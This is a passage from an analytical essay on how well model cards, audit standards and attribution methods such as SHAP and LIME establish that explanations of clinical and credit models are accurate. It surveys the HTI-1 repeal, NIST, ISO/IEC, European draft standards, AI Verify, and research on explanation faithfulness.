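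The third reason is weak. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review. Some do so under the exemption for software whose basis clinicians can review, and the card gave clinicians some of the information needed for that. Developers that claim the exemption must still make the basis reviewable, so part of this information should remain available, but no certification body will check for it. The rule against discrimination has a similar problem. It still requires hospitals to look for tools that might discriminate, but vendors no longer have to supply the source attributes, which ONC had recommended in 2024 as an aid to that search.

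Providers had more success with privacy and security. HHS had proposed to remove all 13 criteria on those subjects, but it kept them after providers objected that they would otherwise have to verify the software's protections themselves. Small and rural providers worried most, because they have the least power to negotiate such protections into a contract. In *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that welcomes the final rule, Gayed (2026) distinguishes security that buyers cannot easily verify from design choices that the market can handle. But a small hospital can't easily verify a vendor's training data either, and it has no more bargaining power when it asks for a model card.

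Yusuf Yeşil (2026), a physician who writes on health AI, expects hospitals to need specialised staff, data validation and governance committees to replace the cards. His article, *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, also reports that Epic, a large health records vendor, has promised to keep providing transparency documents voluntarily. Smaller developers may not do the same. The vendors' trade body, the EHR Association (2026), was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations, but its statement on the final rule does not mention model cards.

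### How often clinicians opened the cards

Nonalgorithmic and Pennic both report that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, but neither gives a figure, and there seems to be no public count. The claim may well be true, since a nurse on a night shift has little reason to read about a model's training data when an alert goes off. Vendors could probably produce a count, because health-record software routinely logs which screens people open.

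Even an accurate count of how many clinicians opened the cards would be easy to misread. Some commenters told ONC that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, governance and safety. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 clinicians, and only the eight on its AI committee read the card for each new tool. Over 99.7% of clinicians would never have opened a card, even though the committee used one in every decision. Judging whether the cards were useful would require knowing how often a committee rejected a tool, restricted it or tested it locally because of what it had read.

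A card can also have an effect before anybody reads it. A developer that must state who tested its tool on outside data may arrange a test to avoid leaving the entry blank. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for HTI-1, but comparing developers' validation studies from before and after January 2025 would be a reasonable way to try.

### Unread cards and false cards

ONC objected to the model cards because people did not read them, not because they were false. These problems need different remedies. If a card is accurate but unread, the hospital can shorten it or give it to someone with the time and authority to act on it. But someone has to test the product if the card is wrong, because finding more readers for it would only mislead more people.

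Epic's sepsis model shows how documentation can mislead people who read it. Epic had told customers that the model had a 0.76 to 0.83 chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a figure of 0.63 from about 38,000 stays at their own hospital, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic disputed the analysis. Its figures may have been accurate for the patients and definitions it used, but a hospital in Michigan that relied on them would have expected far too much of the model. Under HTI-1, the hospital could have looked up whether anyone had tested the model elsewhere, but it would still have needed to test it on its own patients.

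The same distinction applies to the FDA's exemption. A doctor may ignore the stated basis of a recommendation because she is busy, or she may read it carefully and believe it even though it misdescribes the model. Better screen design might help with the first problem. The second requires comparing the explanation with the model, and experiments can show how often clinicians would notice the error unaided.

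Hospitals can replace some of what they are losing. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 attributes into their contracts, ask for them again at every model update, and keep their own records of the alerts and outputs that staff overrule. These records describe what a tool did in practice, which a vendor's card written beforehand cannot do.

The essay's example is a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). A system that passes every doubtful case to a human would produce a similar number while working as intended, so the figure doesn't prove that the AI was wrong about those requests. A hospital with similar records could review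 the files of the overruled cases to find out whether the AI had made mistakes or had passed on doubtful cases as intended.

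## How do audit frameworks and standards check an explainability claim?

A hospital or bank that can't test a vendor's model itself can hire an auditor, or ask whether the vendor follows a recognised standard. What it learns depends on which of three checks the audit or standard involves. A process check confirms that the vendor has a procedure, such as a rule that staff review the explanations before each release. A document check confirms that the file contains a particular item, such as a dated SHAP chart. A vendor can pass both of these checks even if its charts are wrong. A correctness check compares the explanation with the model, for example by raising an applicant's income and seeing whether the score moves as the chart implies.

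### What the main frameworks ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general framework for managing AI risk. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management, and ISO/IEC (2025) added TS 6254, a specification on explainability. European standards bodies are drafting standards on transparency and human oversight, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, has published the contents list of the oversight draft. Singapore has AI Verify, which includes software that computes attributions. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows the software's output.

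| Framework | Wording or test | What a check against it can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The model is "explained, validated, and documented" | Process and documents | Voluntary, version 1.0 published January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation gives users the information they need | Process and documents | Published December 2023, open to certification |
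| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | An explanation expresses a "rationale or justification" | Nothing by itself, as it is guidance on methods | Published September 2025 |
| European drafts prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | "Output interpretation support for designated persons" (Part 3) | Process and documents, going by the headings of Part 3 | Drafts; comments on Part 3 closed October 2026 |
| AI Verify | Whether "explanations can be generated for a given model" | Process, documents, and that SHAP runs | In use, framework updated May 2025 |

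NIST's wording comes closest to a correctness check, since validating a model could include validating its explanations. But NIST sets no method or pass mark. Its playbook suggests asking users and affected people whether explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. They can judge clarity, but as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people who need an explanation cannot judge its faithfulness. NIST also does not certify anyone against the framework, so "aligned with NIST" is usually the company's own assessment.

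Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside body can certify how an organisation manages AI, much as it would certify quality management under ISO 9001. The standard calls for companies to document how they verify and validate their systems, but they choose the criteria. If a vendor's criterion is that every release has a SHAP chart, the certifier will look for charts. The certificate covers the vendor's management system, not a credit model that a bank buys from it.

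### Rationales and justifications in TS 6254

TS 6254 is the only one of these documents devoted to explainability, but its definitions are loose. An explanation can express either a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a "justification", which only has to be sufficient for the decision, with no assumption about what the system relied on.

Suppose a credit model checks a list of rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. The first rule refuses applicants from certain postcodes, and the second refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. If an applicant meets both conditions, the model refuses her because of her postcode and never checks her debts. "Your debts exceed half your income" would still count as an explanation under TS 6254, because it is a justification: it would have been enough for a refusal. It would not meet the requirements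 of the EU's Court of Justice or the US commentary on refusal letters, which both require the stated reason to be one the system used.

ISO/IEC presents the specification as a list of approaches that companies can use to comply with regulations, so companies need to choose from it carefully. The specification also allows an explanation for an end user to favour comprehension over faithfulness, for instance by selecting factors that the user can control. Such an explanation may suit the user, but a supervisor would learn less about the model from it.

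TS 6254 defines a property an auditor could measure, "behavioural accuracy", which is the agreement between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system makes. But the debt rule in the example would score perfectly on every applicant it covers, because the model refuses all of them for one reason or the other. The specification also has a clause on evaluating explanations, but citing TS 6254 does not show that a vendor ran any particular test.

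### The European drafts

The European draft standards could matter more, because systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act. In practice, these standards may determine how much explanation Article 13 requires.

The structure of the draft European AI standards has changed several times. In December 2025, a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* page shows. Transparency has moved to Part 2 and human oversight to Part 3. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor that claims to follow "prEN 18229" which part and version it means.

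The contents list for Part 3 includes support for interpreting outputs, training material for the people who oversee a system, and "testing for automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Such a test might show that loan officers follow the score too readily, but not whether the chart beside the score is right. No heading in the list refers to the accuracy of explanations. Testing the people will also be hard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover human oversight requirements, such as the requirement that overseers properly understand a system's capacities and limitations.

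CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional fast track for AI standards. If the public enquiry goes well, there is no formal vote and the drafters address comments in the next version, so anyone who asked for an accuracy test during the enquiry may have to wait. The European Commission must then decide whether to cite each standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*, and the presumption of compliance depends on that citation.

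### An AI Verify report from input to output

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in May 2022 for companies that want to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner", in the words of its announcement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page, the toolkit became open source in June 2023, and the framework has covered generative AI since May 2025. The toolkit's explainability test covers only traditional models.

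A company uploads a saved model file and a test dataset, and the software tests the model as a black box. The company also answers 85 process checks with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The foundation's sample report covers an invented company, ABC, with a model that predicts loan defaults. The entries are placeholders, but they show what a reader would receive.

ABC's model is a logistic regression with eight inputs, about as explainable as credit models get. The only process check for explainability is whether a company that chose a less explainable model documented its reasons. ABC answered "no", and the report warns that ABC may be unable to tell people how its model reaches a recommendation. "Not applicable" would have been a better answer. A company that used several hundred boosted trees and documented its reasons would get a "yes", so a less explainable model can do better on this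 check.

The technical test produces a SHAP chart of the average size of each input's effect. Loan amount has the longest bar, followed by income, age, gender and race. According to the caption, the eight inputs shown account for 100% of the predictions, which must be true because the model has no other inputs. According to the annex, the test determines whether software can generate explanations for the model. SHAP can do this for almost any model that takes a table of inputs, so a company with such a model is unlikely to fail.

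For this particular model, an auditor could easily go further and check the chart against the weights. If the software measures effects on the log-odds of default, and fills in unknown inputs without regard to correlations, the bar for input $i$ should be

$$\text{bar}_i = |\beta_i| \times \text{average of } |x_i - \bar{x}_i|$$

where $\beta_i$ is the input's weight, $x_i$ its value for each applicant and $\bar{x}_i$ its mean. The report contains no such comparison, and boosted trees have no weights to compare with.

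A reader may conclude that SHAP ran on the file that ABC uploaded, and that the loan amount mattered most on average by SHAP's measure. She may also conclude, on the same assumption about correlations, that the model uses race, since an input with a weight of zero would have no bar. The explainability pages don't comment on this, and the report's fairness test covers only gender. The report also suggests that a company with confidential factors could group them into "more generic categories which are non-sensitive", so a lender could merge age, gender and race into "personal details".

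She can't conclude that ABC uses this file to make its decisions. ABC gave her reason to doubt it by answering "no" to a process check on whether it can link each result back to the model and code that produced it. The chart also doesn't show whether a higher income raises or lowers the predicted risk, or why the model turned down any one applicant.

Five pages after the chart, the report gives the model's accuracy as 50%, which a coin toss would match. The chart may describe faithfully how the model makes worthless predictions. On the summary page, three out of three technical tests appear as "successfully run", but this only means that the software finished. One of the three, the robustness test, altered an applicant's data until her age was 0 and her gender was 233,600. (The report does warn that the method was designed for images.)

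### Advice for internal auditors

Internal auditors work for the company but not for the team that built the model. The AI Act doesn't require companies to involve them, but *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, an article by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues at the consultancy Protiviti, sets out what internal auditors should do.

Damen and colleagues follow the usual audit division between design and operation. An auditor first asks whether the system has any method for explaining its outputs and whether that method suits the people who will use it. A high-risk system with no such method has a design deficiency, which may be serious enough to stop the audit there. If the system is already in use, the auditor can apply an explanation tool such as SHAP or LIME to examine how it behaves. Damen and colleagues also recommend checking logs, staff training and the power to override the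 system. They suggest reporting under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. It distinguishes reasonable assurance, a positive conclusion based on extensive work, from limited assurance, which typically means that the auditor found nothing wrong.

They want auditors to determine whether explanations are accurate, but adding another tool only partly achieves this. If the auditor's SHAP chart matches the developer's, the developer probably ran SHAP correctly on the same model, but both charts will share any error that comes from SHAP itself. If the auditor uses LIME and the charts differ, she won't know which one to believe until she changes some inputs and checks how the model's output changes. The article compares eleven methods on criteria including clarity, computing requirements and ease of use, but not faithfulness.

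Damen and colleagues also warn that developers can manipulate explanations to hide bias, and that a convincing explanation can make people less careful. They advise auditors to read explanations alongside the model's performance. In their own example, a credit model misclassified 52 of 200 test loans. A LIME chart for one applicant shows that the model gave her an 82% chance of being a bad risk, mainly because of her low age and low checking account balance, but the chart doesn't show whether she is one of the 52.

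### Four perspectives on one explanation

Before the AI Act, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) proposed a much more demanding audit in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*. They argued that no single discipline can audit explainability, and set out questions from four disciplines.

A technical auditor would ask whether the bank's chart describes the model's decision process "accurately and truthfully". A psychologist would ask whether applicants understand the chart, and whether the bank designed it to inform or steer them. A lawyer would compare it with data protection law. An ethicist would ask whether a refused applicant could use it to detect discrimination and contest the decision.

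These questions cover most of the conditions that must be met before a chart can assure anyone that a refusal was lawful. They include faithfulness, which the usual checklists leave out, and honesty, which matters when a bank has a reason to make itself look good. They don't cover whether the explanation came from the model in use.

The authors call their work a vision paper and leave the procedures to later research. Without them, two auditors could answer the question about truthfulness differently for the same chart. Hiring four kinds of specialist would also be expensive, which may be partly why the frameworks companies use today look more like AI Verify's checklist.

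### An assurance case for a credit model

In an assurance case, the company builds an argument around the claim it wants to make, so no fixed list of questions is required. *The Explainability Trilemma*, another essay from the newsletter Burden of Proof, lists four things that a case about explainability should document: the trade-off between a powerful model, a simple explanation and a faithful one, the inputs for which the company claims faithfulness, the monitoring, and the role of the explanation in decisions. The essay relies on a theorem by Rao showing that an explanation simpler than its model must disagree with the model somewhere. The company must find out whether the explanation and the model disagree on real applicants.

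A short case for the claim "deployers can interpret this credit model's output" might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bank's loan officers can tell from the score how risky an applicant is, and from the chart which inputs lowered the score |
| Trade-off | The bank accepts some error in the charts in return for using boosted trees |
| Evidence about the score | Default rates among past applicants in each band of scores |
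| Evidence about the chart | In 2,000 recent files, staff replaced the three top-ranked inputs with typical values. In 94% of files, the score moved to within 3 points of what the chart implied |
| Evidence about the readers | Thirty officers each saw 20 files and picked which of two changes would raise the score more. They were right 85% of the time |
| Population | Applicants resemble those in the 2,000 files, of whom 96% were salaried and 4% self-employed |
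| Monitoring | Each month the bank repeats the chart test on 200 files, and it withdraws the charts if the pass rate falls below 90% |
| Role in decisions | Officers use the chart to choose files for a manual check. It does not supply the reasons in refusal letters |

The claim also assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the chart passes the test for 95% of salaried applicants but only 70% of self-employed ones. If 4% of applicants are self-employed, the overall pass rate is 94%. If the bank then launches a loan for freelancers and the self-employed share rises to 30%, the rate drops to 87.5%, although neither the model nor SHAP has changed. The pass rate in a monthly sample of 200 files would fall below the 90% limit about five times in six, so the bank would probably notice quickly.

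But the charts for self-employed applicants were wrong three times in ten from the start, which the average didn't show. A supervisor reading the case could ask for results by group, ask why 3 points is close enough, or object if the bank later copied the charts into its refusal letters, which the case rules out. A certificate gives her much less to question. Even with the case, she would need access to the model, or a trusted auditor who has it, to confirm that the bank ran the tests as described.

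### The Ministry of Defence's model cards

The UK Ministry of Defence combines documents with safety cases. Its policy on dependable AI, JSP 936 (November 2024), requires that relevant people "understand AI systems and their outputs" and that teams include AI risks in their wider safety cases. The ministry's Defence AI Centre published guidance in February 2026 that makes model cards mandatory, according to *The Explainability Trilemma*. The cards are part of a five-stage assurance process in which tests produce evidence about identified risks.

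A card has a clearer purpose in such a process than it had under the repealed American health rule. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that operators can tell when an image-recognition system is unreliable. If the card shows that the developers tested the system only in daylight, as it might, the safety case would then have to address night missions.

The essay objects that the guidance doesn't explain how authors should make their hardest choice. An operator with seconds to act needs a simple explanation, and a simple explanation of a powerful model will contain errors. The authors can accept a weaker model, an explanation that is too slow to use, or an error that they measure and record.

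The ministry has also seen a safety case fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who worked on the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A vendor could make the same mistake by starting from "our model is explainable" and collecting only the tests that support it. To guard against this, someone other than the argument's author needs to try to refute it.

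### The case for process checks

Assurance cases take skill to write and review, and each one is different. Process checks are much cheaper. A small vendor can download AI Verify for free and answer its 85 questions without hiring a statistician, and a buyer can compare two vendors' answers. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) allows self-assessment or independent assessment, so a company can assess itself first and pay for an outside review later.

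Process checks can also catch faults that a test of SHAP would miss. At Earnest, the student lender that settled with Massachusetts, employees allegedly chose reasons for refusals from a menu that lacked some of the real ones. An auditor could have found this by asking how employees chose the reasons. Processes also outlast models. If a bank retrains its model in April, a correctness test from March no longer covers the model in use, but a rule that staff repeat the test after every retraining still protects applicants, as long as staff follow it.

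The comparisons are less reliable than they look because companies decide which questions apply to them. ABC answered "yes" to 32 of the 61 checks it considered applicable, or 52%. If it reclassified ten of its "no" answers as "not applicable", it would reach 63% without improving anything. A "yes" also means only that documentary evidence exists.

AI Verify could add a basic correctness check with little extra work. Its software already has the model file and the test data, and its robustness test alters inputs and records how the predictions change. It could run the comparison suggested earlier for lenders, between top-ranked and randomly chosen inputs, and show the result beside the chart. Anyone can write this test, since the toolkit is open source and accepts plug-ins.

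## How accurate are standard explanations when everyone is honest?

Suppose the bank runs SHAP correctly on the model that scored the application and sends the supervisor the whole chart, with −17.5 for income and −12.5 for debt. The software got those figures by comparing the woman with all applicants. An analyst could just as reasonably compare her with applicants from her own region, who earn only slightly more than she does and owe much less.

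The average score in the region is also 60. If we know only her income, her expected score is now 58, because her income is close to that of other people in the region. If we know only her debt, it is 45. With both, the model still gives her 30.

| Order of learning the facts | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 to 58: −2 | 58 to 30: −28 |
| Debt, then income | 45 to 30: −15 | 60 to 45: −15 |
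| Average | −8.5 | −21.5 |

Debt has replaced income as the leading reason, as it did in the earlier comparison with people who barely passed. In that comparison, the average dropped to 50, which might have alerted a careful reader. Here both charts start at 60 and end at 30, so readers can't tell from the totals that the reference group changed. Both charts are correct, but they use different reference groups, and if the bank doesn't name the group, readers have to guess which one it used.

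*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) identifies five choices behind attribution methods, including the choice of reference group. It concludes that no method is free of such assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. With a completed checklist, the supervisor would know which chart she has, but she would still have to decide which comparison suits her purpose.

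### Inputs that move together

Another of the five choices is how to fill in the inputs treated as unknown. "Interventional" SHAP draws them from the reference group regardless of the known inputs, while "conditional" SHAP draws them from people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent of one another.

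Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, in a country where postcode tracks income perfectly. A low income lowers one applicant's score from 60 to 30. Interventional SHAP attributes −30 to income and nothing to postcode. Conditional SHAP attributes −15 to each, because learning either one reveals the other. Postcode therefore gets half the drop, even though changing it would not change the score.

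Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional and conditional SHAP values are each useful for different purposes. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with average values, one after another. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. In a simulated drug study, the conditional ranking was better at finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that affected patients' response.

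A refusal letter should therefore use the interventional version, because the letter has to describe the lender's model. But that version scores combinations nobody has, such as a tiny salary with an enormous mortgage payment, and the model may behave strangely on them. A supervisor looking for hidden discrimination might prefer the conditional version, because it can give a bar to a characteristic that the model uses only through proxies. Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

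### The Bank of England staff experiment

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England's model review division reported an experiment on how much correlation matters. Their post, *Explainability in machine learning*, appeared on the bank's staff blog, which does not necessarily reflect the bank's views.

They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features (inputs). The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. The correlations were mostly weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, which the authors consider typical of credit and economic data. In both datasets the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the authors knew how much each feature mattered.

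The researchers fitted four models to each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. They then applied four explanation methods: SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when a feature's values are shuffled. For the top ten features, they compared each method's ranking with the true one, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. They repeated everything 500 times.

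With independent features, every method recovered the true ranking almost perfectly. With correlated features, median agreement with the true ranking typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. A ranking of ten features that puts the most important one last and keeps the others in order would score 0.45. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no influence moved up.

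These are poor results for such an easy problem, but they do not show that the explanations misdescribed the models. The "true" ranking came from the coefficients that generated the data, and a fitted model may work differently. If loan amount and monthly repayment are correlated, a random forest may rely on the loan amount even though the repayment produced the outcome. An explanation that ranks loan amount first would then be scored as wrong even though it describes the forest correctly.

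The distinction is clearest in the linear regression. Chen and colleagues show that interventional SHAP scores each input by multiplying its fitted weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference group's mean. These scores describe the fitted model exactly. If a ranking based on them differs from the ranking in the data, the cause must be the fitted weights, the spread of the inputs or sampling error in the software.

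The experiment therefore tests whether an analyst can learn what drives an outcome by explaining a model of it. The results are relevant to a bank that uses SHAP charts to find out why people default. To test whether explanations accurately show why a particular model refused an applicant, someone would need to repeat the experiment and check the explanations against each fitted model.

Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related features and reporting one figure per group. This would help, but only if the bank fixes the groups in advance, because the choice of groups can change which reason comes first in a refusal letter. They also suggest relying less on attribution and more on "what if" tests, in which a tester changes the inputs and observes the output.

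### Retraining the same model

Correlation also makes rankings change when a bank retrains its model on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that one might want from a ranking of inputs:

- It is faithful if it orders the inputs by their importance in the particular model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
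- It is complete if it puts one input of every pair ahead of the other.

No ranking of a model's inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse which of two inputs matters more. The proof takes four lines and has been checked by computer. A complete ranking has to put one input above the other, say income above the ratio of debt to income. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, so it is unfaithful to those that rely more on the ratio.

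The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the interesting question is how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In boosted trees, the input chosen first accounts for much of the information it shares with correlated inputs, so later trees are less likely to use them. In a test with single-split trees and a correlation of 0.9, the input chosen first appeared in about twice as many splits as the others in its group. Two equally informative inputs swap ranks in half of all pairs of retrained models. Real pairs such as income and the debt ratio are seldom exactly equal, so one would usually rank higher more often. The problem disappears if the inputs are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the procedure is built to favor one input over the other.

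Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, which brought reversals below 1%. Equally important inputs then come out as ties. They warn that a lender's refusal letter could otherwise depend on the random seed used in training. But the model that refused the applicant could also depend on that seed, and the lender has to state what that model used. In an average over 25 models, 24 never scored the applicant. The average is better suited to a supervisor who wants to know what this kind of model generally relies on, or whether last year's chart will still hold after the next retraining.

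### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can also give different explanations of one model. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

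Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. On a dataset about reoffending with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset with twenty inputs, and severe on news text. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when the researchers divided the pictures into regions (a rank correlation of 0.90). Two methods that scored single pixels showed almost no agreement (a correlation of 0.001).

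In a separate survey, researchers and engineers were asked which of two conflicting explanations they would trust. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, a scorecard might add 1 point for every €1,000 of income and subtract 2 for every €1,000 of debt, and an applicant might earn €20,000 less than average and owe €5,000 more. A gradient method measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in each input, so it ranks debt first, by 2 to 1. SHAP measures how far each input moves her score from the average, so it ranks income first, with −20 points against −10 for debt. Both rankings are correct, and the model is simple enough for anyone to read. The data scientists struggled partly because nobody had told them what each method measures.

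*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two methods that fill in missing inputs from the same unsuitable group can give the same misleading answer.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether image heat maps, also called saliency maps, reflect what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, which should completely change any map that depends on learning. Maps from several methods did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, stayed much the same and looked like the output of an edge detector. A method that passes this check may still produce unfaithful maps, because the check only rules out methods that ignore the weights. Later studies, which Seth and Sankarapu (2025) review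 in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, found that the outcome also depends on details such as the similarity measure and the order in which the layers are randomised.

### Impossibility theorems for attribution

An applicant who sees a negative bar for income may reasonably conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear", including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, each input's share depends only on its own curve.

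A model whose only input is income shows the problem with completeness, the requirement that contributions add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the average. If an applicant scores 10 points above average, income must get +10, whether the score curve at her income is rising, falling or flat. She wants to know how a small change in income would affect her score, but the +10 only measures how far her score is from the average.

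The general result concerns any rule for reading the bars. Let sensitivity be the rate at which the rule recognises models where more income helps, and specificity the rate at which it recognises models where more income hurts, each taken for the worst model of its kind. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

and a coin toss already achieves a total of 1. The theorem has two conditions. Some people in the reference group must have incomes outside the range that the applicant is asking about, which is nearly always true. And the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy this. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

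Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the bad cases in their worst-case theorem were rare in practice, training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP was close to guessing both at finding the direction in which to change an input and at detecting whether small changes mattered. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The researchers recommend changing the input many times and running the model each time.

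This is compatible with SHAP's success on Chen and colleagues' Lending Club data. They replaced a linear model's inputs with average values, which is the comparison SHAP makes. Bilodeau and colleagues studied smaller changes in more flexible models.

The bank's boosted trees fall outside the theorem as stated, because their scores change in steps rather than along slopes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) address trees directly in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other people, it lets the recipient rule out some pattern of scores that the applicant's score alone would have allowed. For decision trees of unlimited depth, exact SHAP values rule out no such pattern, because the tree can give each person in the sample a tiny branch of their own and so assign them any score without changing the applicant's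 chart.

SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth. This helps less with boosted models, because 300 trees with three levels each can amount to a single tree with 900 levels. For complex models, a counterfactual that names some change leading to approval is uninformative about other people. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the smallest such change tells the recipient that the model would also have refused anyone who differs from the applicant by less than that. A bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by adding this kind of guarantee, or by stating how stable the score is under small changes.

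### Rao's complexity gap

The results so far concern particular methods. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, sets out a limit on explanation in general. He treats a model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function $g$ that approximates $f$ and is simple enough for people to interpret. He measures the complexity $K$ of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that calculates it. His complexity gap theorem then states that, for some constant $c$,

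$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

If $g$ matched $f$ on every input, the program for $g$ would also compute $f$. The shortest program for $f` would then be no longer than the one for $g$, which contradicts the assumption that $f$ is more complex than $g$.

Rao goes on to argue that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The argument runs as follows:

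1. Without restrictions on capability, developers can deploy models of any complexity.
2. People can follow explanations only up to some limited complexity.
3. By the complexity gap theorem, an explanation within that limit must differ from a sufficiently complex model somewhere.
4. As the gap in complexity grows, the error stops being negligible.

The first premise is reasonable. The second is doubtful as Rao measures it, because a short program can be baffling and a long list of simple rules can be easy to follow. The third depends on his definition of an explanation as a simplified copy of the model. An explanation such as "With 15% less debt, we would have approved the loan" can be exactly true of a model with a billion parameters without being a copy of it.

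The fourth step is the weakest. Rao supports it with a lower bound on the error, but that bound is only the smallest amount by which a single output could be wrong, and it does not grow with the model's complexity. It amounts to one wrong decision somewhere when the model approves or refuses applicants, and it can be arbitrarily close to zero when the output is a score that can take any value. Rao distinguishes between worst-case and average error. The three goals do conflict if one wrong answer among all conceivable inputs counts as failure, but the theorem leaves open the possibility of meeting all three if a regulator cares about the average error over real applicants.

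Rao shows that for a purely random function, much simpler explanations are almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. His proof only covers explanations up to about 18% of the function's complexity, though he states the result for longer ones too. Credit models learn regularities in data, so simple explanations of them are unlikely to be wrong that often.

His practical advice is sounder than the impossibility theorem. A rule that requires "full explainability" should specify how much error it allows and how complex an explanation may be, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a model could comply.

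### Accuracy on the inputs met in use

*The Explainability Trilemma* accepts Rao's theorem but argues that the disagreement between explanation and model may occur where it does no harm. A model that reads retinal scans might behave oddly for combinations of measurements that no eye can have, and a simple explanation could be wrong about all of them without misleading any doctor. One of Rao's results supports this argument by showing that a much simpler explanation can achieve a given average error if real inputs occupy a small, regular part of the space of possible inputs.

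A bank can measure this on recent applicants $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If the explanation predicts a score $g(x_i)$ for each, and $t$ is the largest error the bank accepts, then

$$\text{agreement} = \text{share of applicants for whom } |f(x_i) - g(x_i)| \le t$$

A SHAP chart for one person doesn't predict other people's scores, so the bank first has to turn it into a prediction, such as how the score will change when typical values replace the top three inputs. The number of files tested also limits what the bank can claim. If 2,000 randomly chosen files contain no failures, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15%, or 15 misleading charts in every 10,000.

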